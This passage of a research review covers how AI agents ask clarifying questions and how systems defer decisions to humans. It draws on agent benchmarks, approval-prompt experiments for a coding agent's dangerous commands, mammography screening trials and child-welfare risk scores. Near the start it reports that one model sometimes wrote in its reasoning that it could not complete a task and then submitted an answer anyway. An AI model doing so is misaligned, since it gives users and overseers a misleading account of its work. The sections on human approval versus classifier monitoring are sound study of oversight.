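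These agents failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 filtered on a database column that, according to its instructions, did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not complete the task, then submitted an answer anyway.

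In code, all four models resolved a smaller share of blockers than the best model did in databases. The benchmark's public page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, suggests that models have strong expectations about ordinary programming practice and fill gaps with common defaults. This would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked so rarely on SWE-Bench Pro.

### What Ask-F1 rewards

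Ask-F1 has no terms for the penalties attached to a question or a failure, so it can give a higher score to the agent with the larger total penalty. Suppose a task has four blockers. The first agent asks ten questions, resolves all four blockers and completes the task. Its precision is 40% and its recall 100%, for an Ask-F1 of 57%. The second asks two questions, both relevant, and fails because two blockers remain. Its precision is 100% and its recall 50%, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. If the penalty is 100 for a failure and 5 for each question, the first agent's total is 50 and the second's is 110.

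In the benchmark's longer list of models, Kimi K2.6 had a higher Ask-F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the database tasks (52% against 44%) but solved fewer of them (29% against 35%). The pass rate is the better guide for a user who minds a failed task more than time spent answering questions.

Pass rates on this benchmark have risen quickly. In the April 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate over both domains, at 24%. Trinh and colleagues later measured 27% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' October 2026 ranking lists GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.9 and Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7. These are probably also pass rates, since scores in an earlier version of the ranking match the pass rates over both domains.

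So the failure to ask that Trinh and colleagues found in the spring was not a lasting limit of language models. However, the newer scores do not show how many questions the models asked, and a model could have improved partly by asking more often. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so later models may have trained on some of them.

If an agent has a pass rate of 80% with three independent attempts at each task, its success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 42% to 80%, depending on how unevenly its successes are spread over the tasks. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for a company that runs each task once.

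### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent to ask better questions. The agent was built on Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. It gained 0.3 for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one already resolved. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had resolved.

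These numbers set an implicit threshold for asking. With four blockers, a successful question earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end. If the chance that a question will succeed is p, asking is worthwhile when

0.55·p > 0.1·(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 15%. The reward therefore encourages questions that will probably turn out to be useless, as long as there is at least about a one in six chance of success. A designer whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

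The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks from one domain, either databases or code, and tested it on 30 other tasks from each. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose. The reward did not depend on whether the agent completed the task, so the higher pass rate suggests that better questions improved the agent's work. Training on database tasks also improved the questions in code tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training in the same domain. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical gaps in databases.

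Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than three points. The program that judged whether a question was relevant also acted as the simulated human in both training and testing. Some of the gain could therefore come from the agent learning to phrase questions in a form that this program accepts.

A higher rate of asking can be misleading. ProactiveBench, described in The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, tests 22 models that process images as well as text on tasks they can answer only after requesting help, such as having someone move an object that blocks the view. The models identified 98.3% of objects in plain sight but 8.2% of hidden ones. Some models requested help fairly often. The researchers then replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret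 a sketch. One model's rate of choosing a request rose from 37% to 49%, so its earlier requests were not evidence that it had recognised what was missing.

The Decoder reports that the same researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models, rewarding a correct answer more than a request. Their accuracy rose to 37.4% and 38.6%, slightly above the 34.0% of the best of the 22 untrained models. A reward that includes the final answer gives the model a reason to skip questions it doesn't need, whereas the reward for resolving blockers discourages them only through the small penalty. But the tasks were short and had a single gap, and most answers were still wrong after training.

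### When the answer arrives

An agent can ask the right question too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the value of an answer depends on when the agent gets it. They used 84 of the shortened tasks from *LHAW* but did not let the agents ask questions. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing fact at a chosen moment, such as that the result should be a CSV file. This separates the value of the information from the agent's skill at noticing that the information is missing.

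To decide when to supply the missing fact, the researchers first ran each agent on the complete instructions and counted its actions. They then supplied the fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. For comparison, they also tested the agent with the fact from the start and without it throughout. With four models and three attempts per condition, the experiment took 6,048 runs.

They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits itself to work that depends on the missing fact. Let V(0) be the value of having the information at the start and C(t) the share of the actions up to time t that depended on it. Their model limits the value at time t to

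V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t)).

If half of an agent's actions so far relied on a wrong guess about the goal, and the agent cannot undo them, the human's answer can be worth at most half of what it would have been worth at the start.

The table gives pass@3 for the main groups of tasks. Each pair is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing fact and benchmark | Pairs | Start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
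|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
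| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 65 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but did not help after 70%. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. An agent that does not know which table holds the customer records can often find it by exploring the database, and that exploration remains useful once the agent gets the answer. But if the agent is wrong about the format of its output, it may have to redo all the work that followed the mistake.

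Learning a constraint late still helped agents on SWE-Bench Pro, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any kind of answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. An agent that learned the constraint after 90% of the run had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 if it never learned it. Late information about goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. The clearest support for the claim comes from input information on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 with an answer at 90% and 0.33 with none, a difference of about two pairs out of 28.

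Late answers may have helped with code because an agent can rewrite a function after learning that it was wrong, so the assumption that an agent cannot undo its actions does not hold. Mistakes would be harder to undo in tasks that involve sending messages or deleting files.

Even the sharp drop for goals on MCP-Atlas depends on few tasks. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 between 10% and 30% of the run is a difference of five pairs out of 18, and some of those pairs are the same task attempted by different models. MCP-Atlas runs are also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of a run is only one or two actions. The result supports checking the goal before starting work, but it does not show that an agent on an eight-hour task can wait until 10% of the run, or 48 minutes, to ask.

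Gulati and colleagues then let three models choose when to ask, in 300 attempts at tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of attempts, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. But their evidence that agents need to ask early comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal partway through made no reliable difference at any of the five moments tested, so the experiment does not show that these agents did worse by asking late, though they may have done so.

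The rates of asking also differ widely from those in *LHAW*, where the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts on TheAgentCompany. The studies used different selections of tasks and prompts, and the study with the lower rates told its agents outright that information might be missing. A company should therefore use its own prompts and tasks to measure how often an agent asks.

### Simulated people who answer at once

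In all these long-task experiments, a program plays the human. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. HiL-Bench's simulated user either returns the prepared answer to a blocker or replies "irrelevant question". Fixed replies make the test repeatable and make it clear whether a question was useful.

The program that simulates a human in HiL-Bench can be stricter than a person. In a check against human judgements, it recognised 91% of the relevant questions, so an agent that asked properly would sometimes get no help. If one question covers two blockers, the program answers only one, whereas a colleague would probably answer both. Asking several things at once was the most common fault that Pu and colleagues found in agents.

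In other respects the program is much easier to work with than a person. It has the right answer to every relevant question, whereas a real user may not have decided what counts as a quick pit stop, or may remember the wrong figure. A real user may also get irritated by a sixth question and start to answer carelessly. Agents can misread even a clear answer. A language model that reviewed the *LHAW* attempts found a misinterpreted reply in 30% of GPT-5.2's attempts with questions and 13% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

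The program also replies immediately. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.5 questions per database task. If a person took 20 minutes to answer each one and the agent stopped to wait, the task would take an extra hour and a half. The agent could not avoid this delay by asking everything at the start, because it finds most of the blockers only as it works.

The timing experiment gives a rough idea of how a delayed reply affects an agent that keeps working while it waits. If the agent asks about the goal at the start but the user answers 30% of the way through the run, the success rate on MCP-Atlas would be about 0.50 instead of 0.80. A reply that takes three minutes arrives at that 30% point if the agent finishes in ten minutes. If the agent works for eight hours, the same reply arrives less than 1% of the way through, but by then the agent may already have taken more actions than a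 whole MCP-Atlas task contains. Gulati and colleagues tested no run longer than about 120 actions, so their results do not show whether the loss depends on the share of the task completed or on the number of actions taken.

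## Experiments on people who receive deferred decisions

Tests on recorded decisions assume that people would judge a case the same way if a system had deferred it to them. Several experiments have checked this assumption.

### Telling people that the system deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where wind and heat often set off the camera with no animal in view. A group of models scored each photograph, and the system deferred those with scores in a range where people did better. They recruited 198 people online and showed each person 80 deferred photographs, asking whether each one contained an animal. The message beside the photograph varied, with 20 photographs for each version.

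| Message | Photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the system had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated more because they expected a hard photograph, but they didn't record how long people looked.

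Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so the prediction could correct fewer answers there. If both effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy only when the model was right on more than 63% of deferred cases. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on half of them.

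That choice also made the photographs unusually hard. In the records the researchers used to tune the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. The participants were different people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a designer who expected 96% accuracy on deferred cases like these would greatly overestimate how well people do.

### When the system withholds part of its advice

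A deferral message can also change which errors people make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it alone or together, so the clinicians made three separate treatment decisions for each patient.

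Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that wrong predictions were replaced with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect rejector, the researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw a deferral message or would have seen one.

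| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The Serengeti test had only one question per photograph, so a deferral never appeared beside other answers, where it could be mistaken for a "no".

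Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise from 31% to 42%. No comparison group continued without AI to test this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the group that had used one was older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

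Even so, a shift of this size could reverse a deferral decision. Suppose a missed treatment carries a loss of 100 and an unneeded one a loss of 20, half the patients need treatment, and the clinician's time adds no loss. A deferred decision then has an expected loss of 19.5 at the error rates without AI and 25.1 at the rates after a deferral message. If the model's own expected loss is 22, a rejector trained on decisions made without AI would defer, and each deferral would add about 3 to the expected loss.

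### Choosing cases that suit people

People can also do better on deferred cases than on ordinary ones, if the rejector has learned what they are good at. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, trained one model to classify distorted photographs and another to predict whether a person would classify them correctly. The system delegated a photograph when the second model was more confident than the first. The 196 participants each labelled 20 photographs.

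| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated photographs, participants told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated photographs, participants not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The first two rows are the fair comparison, and there the message made no reliable difference. The 17-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't show that delegation improved anyone's judgement, because the groups labelled different photographs. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation raised people's confidence, which improved their accuracy and satisfaction. But they measured confidence after the task, so people may have felt confident because they had just recognised most of their photographs.

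The experiment supports the use of recorded answers. The rejector had learned from other people's labels, collected without AI, and it still delegated photographs that suited the new participants. The classifier would have got only 60% of these photographs right. When the participants labelled them and the classifier labelled the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the classifier alone. However, a session lasted about ten minutes, too short to show how people would perform after a day of such work.

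### Why people delegate badly

Sometimes the person decides what to hand over, as when a programmer chooses which of an agent's changes to check. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people delegating to a model with a model delegating to people, using 449 crowd workers who each classified 100 photographs. The workers were right on 71.7% alone and 74.0% when they could pass photographs to the model. The model was right on 77.0% alone, so the workers would have scored higher by passing it every photograph.

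Accuracy rose to 87.0% when people's answers replaced the model's on its uncertain cases. The participants in that group classified all 100 photographs rather than receiving only the delegated ones, and the researchers combined their answers with the model's afterwards, so this result rests on the same assumption as the tests on recorded decisions.

In a second experiment, with 453 people, the researchers advised one group to delegate to the model unless they were certain. The share of photographs delegated rose from 13% to 34%, so people were willing to use the model, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which could be due to chance. Delegating automatically whenever people reported any doubt gave an accuracy of 77.5%.

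Fügener and colleagues attribute people's poor delegation to poor knowledge of their own ability. On photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right, average certainty was almost unrelated to average accuracy. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer after every photograph did not improve their delegation.

It probably also matters that some photographs are hard for both people and the model. People in the second experiment who were free to choose were right on 87% of the photographs they kept and felt certain about. If that also held under automatic delegation, the model was right on only about 59% of the photographs it received, far below its average of 77%. Similarly, the bank that judges its analysts by their average error rate can misjudge how well they do on the cases a model hands them.

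A deferral system could collect its experts' confidence ratings and send cases with low ratings to someone else. These results suggest that this would work worst on hard cases, which are often the ones a rejector sends to experts.

### How long it takes to regain control

Participants in the experiments described so far could take their time, but a driver whose automated car reaches the limit of its abilities may have only a few seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

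Drivers' average takeover times range across studies from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, in a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, looking away from the road, or taking over for the first time in the experiment. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

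Part of the variation comes from how much time drivers had. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that drivers responded in an average of 1.1 seconds when they had three seconds, and 3.0 seconds when they had seven. Another review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully, and a third suggested allowing ten. A driver can therefore grab the wheel within three seconds and still need several more to understand the traffic. A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), likewise notes that drivers with more time generally respond later but perform better.

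Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average, and that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well. If 99 drivers respond in 3 seconds and one takes 12, the average is 3.09 seconds, but a car that allows 7 seconds doesn't give that one driver enough time.

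The driving studies support the earlier objection to the switching model, that people aren't at full skill the moment they take over. They don't show how long someone would need to catch up with an agent that has been working for hours. A driver can see most of what they need to know by looking at the road, but someone called into a long programming task may have to read through what the agent has done.

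### The cost of a badly timed question

Takeover studies measure time only until the driver has control, so they leave out the time needed to return to an interrupted activity. When an office worker answers an agent's questions, the review cost, c, should include that time.

Suppose a worker needs four minutes to read about a task, one minute to answer an agent's question about it, and, if the question interrupted them, five more minutes to get back into their own work. The question takes ten minutes if it interrupts them and five if it arrives between two jobs. Four separate interruptions would take 40 minutes. If the agent saved the four questions for a break, and the worker had to read about the task only once, they would take eight.

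While waiting for the break, the agent either stops or continues on a guess, and a late answer can be worth much less, as it was on some tasks in the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues. An agent should interrupt only when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the extra time the interruption takes from the person, so it needs an estimate of how busy the person is.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

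Frequent requests may also make people less likely to notice an important one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this with the company's programming agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve its actions, and users approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary work. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those that appear dangerous.

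A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the automated check on the same commands.

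| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the check's rate stayed flat.

The testers also did little to make up for the check's misses. They caught 15% of the dangerous commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. Blocking every command flagged by either the check or the tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might still have a useful role, because these testers met the dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. Someone who received only a few suspicious commands a day might read them more carefully.

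These figures warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a deleted file than a real user would. The commands were also planted, and a classifier may catch a command unrelated to the task more easily than a plausible mistake by the agent.

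Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless. It also doesn't report how many testers saw the command late in a session, or whether its position was random. If testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, some of the decline could be due to which testers were left rather than a change in their attention.

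Even so, 13.6% is not a reassuring figure for human approval. The commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated might be expected to take more care than usual. The rate in real work could be higher or lower, but a designer should not assume that a person will notice a dangerous command just because the agent asks for approval.

If the decline is real, the experiment can't show whether testers got tired or learned from dozens of harmless prompts that the right answer is always yes. A break should help with tiredness, which is what the FALCON simulations model. If testers instead learned to answer yes, sending fewer harmless prompts would help more than a break.

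Extra prompts reduce the value of the others. Suppose one command in 50 is dangerous, letting it through costs $1,000, and each review costs $1. Reviewing 50 commands then costs $50. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands, the reviews prevent an expected $170 in losses. If extra prompts lower that rate to 5%, the reviews prevent only $50, the same amount they cost.

### A rejector trained on old decisions

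The expert's accuracy can therefore change with how many cases the system sends, how many of them are routine, and what information the system gives the expert. A rejector trained on old decisions does not account for these changes.

Suppose a classifier's chance of being right varies evenly from 60% to 100% across cases, and reviews are free. When experts reviewed a random quarter of the cases, they were right 90% of the time. The rejector therefore defers every case where the classifier is less than 90% likely to be right, which is three-quarters of them. But if the experts' accuracy falls by two points for every extra tenth of the cases they receive, they are right only 80% of the time at the new workload.

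| How the team sets the cut-off | Cut-off | Share deferred | Expert accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the old records | 90% | 75% | 80% | 83.8% |
| By retraining until it stops changing | 83% | 58% | 83% | 86.8% |
| By counting the effect on other reviews | 77.5% | 44% | 86% | 87.7% |

Retraining once on the new data would not be enough. The team would lower the cut-off to 80%, but the experts would then get fewer cases and improve to 85%, so the cut-off would be too low. With repeated retraining, the cut-off would settle at 83%, where it matches the experts' accuracy. That would still defer too many cases, because each extra deferral makes the experts slightly less accurate on all the others.

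To find the best cut-off, the team needs to measure how accuracy changes with workload, which requires data from more than one workload. It could vary the number of deferrals from week to week and mix in some cases with known answers. These should be about as difficult as the real cases and not recognisable as tests, or the team will be measuring how people perform when they know someone is checking.

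## Deferral in medical screening, child welfare and driverless cars

Swedish breast-screening sites tested how well radiologists perform at a new workload in a large randomised trial called MASAI, which compared them with colleagues who kept the old workload. Unlike the readers in the retrospective tests, the radiologists given the new workload were working under the new system when they read the mammograms.

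### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

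The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the protocol required them to read the image before turning on the marks.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts in the last row of the table.

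| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

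The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target by a small margin. The difference was 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. However, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction.

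Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within the two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help the patient, but others might never have caused harm.

Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in-situ cancers, which are the least likely to spread. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this measure counts every detected cancer as a success, including any that would have been harmless.

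In this trial, the program chose the number of readers and gave them scores and marks. Using fewer readers would not by itself find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks, while the savings came from using fewer readers. The trial tested both together, so it cannot confirm this.

Radiologists used their own judgment as well as the program's scores. The protocol told them to recall women who scored in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The study involved sixteen radiologists, all but two with more than five years of experience, and one type of mammography machine. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might get more false alarms.

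### Observational evidence from Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a different program at 12 German sites. The study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them in the AI group. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The program tagged some mammograms as normal, and its "safety net" warned a radiologist who had just cleared a mammogram that the program had rated highly suspicious.

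PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and a mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists used the software for mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of readers and the program's tag. The correction made a large difference.

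| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the raw data, the AI group had a 16% higher recall rate than the other group. After the correction, its recall rate was slightly lower than the other group's, and its lead in cancers found had grown from 8% to 18%. The correction is reasonable, and the researchers got similar results with other methods. But it can only account for influences they measured, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls is less secure in PRAIM than in MASAI. PRAIM has the advantage of variety, since it included 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. It lists Vara, the company that sells the software, among its authors' employers.

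In PRAIM, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 warnings. They changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. Until then, no one can calculate the radiologists' error rate on these cases, which a rejector would need.

### When the program clears cases alone

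In both studies, a person read every mammogram, so the systems' coverage was zero. The systems affected only how much human attention each case received.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if no one read the mammograms tagged as normal, readings would fall by 57% and the detection rate would still be 17% higher than without AI. Radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group, or about one in 7,700.

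That estimate counts only the cancers that radiologists noticed, and the tag may have made them less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or warning. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the program had classified as normal, or one in about 4,300. The difference means that 20 could be too low, but it does not prove that the tag caused radiologists to miss cancers, because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI.

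*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of automatic clearance in which 31,301 women's mammograms each went through two procedures. One was standard double reading. In the other, the program cleared low-risk cases by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The second procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

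However, it also raised the recall rate by 15%, more than the trial allowed. The program did not recall anyone in the low-risk group, so the extra recalls must have come from cases that radiologists read with AI support. A clinic could therefore save reading time and still create more work for the staff who do follow-up tests.

### Fixed cut-offs

Each of these systems compares a risk score with a preset cut-off, as in Chow's rule for a fixed rejection rate, instead of using a jointly trained rejector. The cut-offs in MASAI and PRAIM also do not depend on which mammograms radiologists read well, although CoDoC's retrospective tests used that information.

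The makers of the MASAI program had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% in the trial scored 10. PRAIM's developers used older German data to set a cut-off that would tag 60% of mammograms as normal, but the actual share was 57%. Such differences affect staffing. If 10% of the mammograms in MASAI had scored 10, radiologists would have had to do about 1,500 more second readings.

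The same cut-off can also select different cases when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of a program, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites showed that current images differed enough from earlier data to require a new cut-off. A clinic therefore needs to check its deferral rate after every update, even if it keeps the same cut-off.

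These studies show that a simple rule can save experts a lot of time in practice. None compared such a rule with a learned rejector, so they do not show how much more time the methods in the theory sections would save.

MASAI also had a safe fallback for technical failure. When the software failed to score the mammograms of 342 women in the AI group, two radiologists read them as usual. The clinics could do this because they still had enough radiologists for double reading. A clinic that had cut its staff by 44% could handle a few hundred such cases over 20 months, but it could not double-read every mammogram if the software failed for a week.

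### Faulty risk scores in child welfare

When a program malfunctions, wrong scores are harder to notice than missing ones. A program malfunctioned in this way in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The county introduced the program in August 2016, and it uses government records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

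Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program displayed wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction.

Workers did pay attention to the program. The share of reports they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but among those that deserved the mandatory label, it rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the program more often when it was wrong:

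- Workers sent 66% of all reports labelled mandatory for investigation, but 57% of those that had the label by mistake.
- Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise.
- Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation was about the same however low the displayed score was.

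These workers did much better than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the county's records, which often contained the correct information the program had missed. They had also learned the job before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later might not read the records as well.

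The study does not show that workers recognised the scores as faulty. Workers who gave the score only limited weight might have produced the same pattern by ordering an investigation after hearing an alarming account and finding a long family history. The result is equally useful to the county either way, but it depends on workers having the time and information to form their own view, because a person who receives only the program's output has nothing to compare it with.

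The study also does not show how often workers were right, because De-Arteaga and colleagues used the recalculated score as their standard, and that score is itself only a prediction. They also checked whether investigators later offered a family services. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services in more than half of the cases where the displayed score had been too low and in 15% of the others. But this check covers only families that workers chose to investigate. The errors were also not randomly assigned, so the affected reports may have differed in other ways. Most of the errors were small, and workers still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation.

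A randomised trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence about the value of such scores when they are correct. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have their scores shown to the deciding team or hidden from it. Children whose scores were shown later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. They also did better on a combined index of possible harm, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

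The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The program summarised the family's history without using the new allegation, and Grimon and Mills suggest that this summary left teams freer to consider what had changed. They estimate that the teams did better with the program than the program would have done alone. They modelled how the program would have done alone because the law did not allow them to test it.

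### Two kinds of handover in driving

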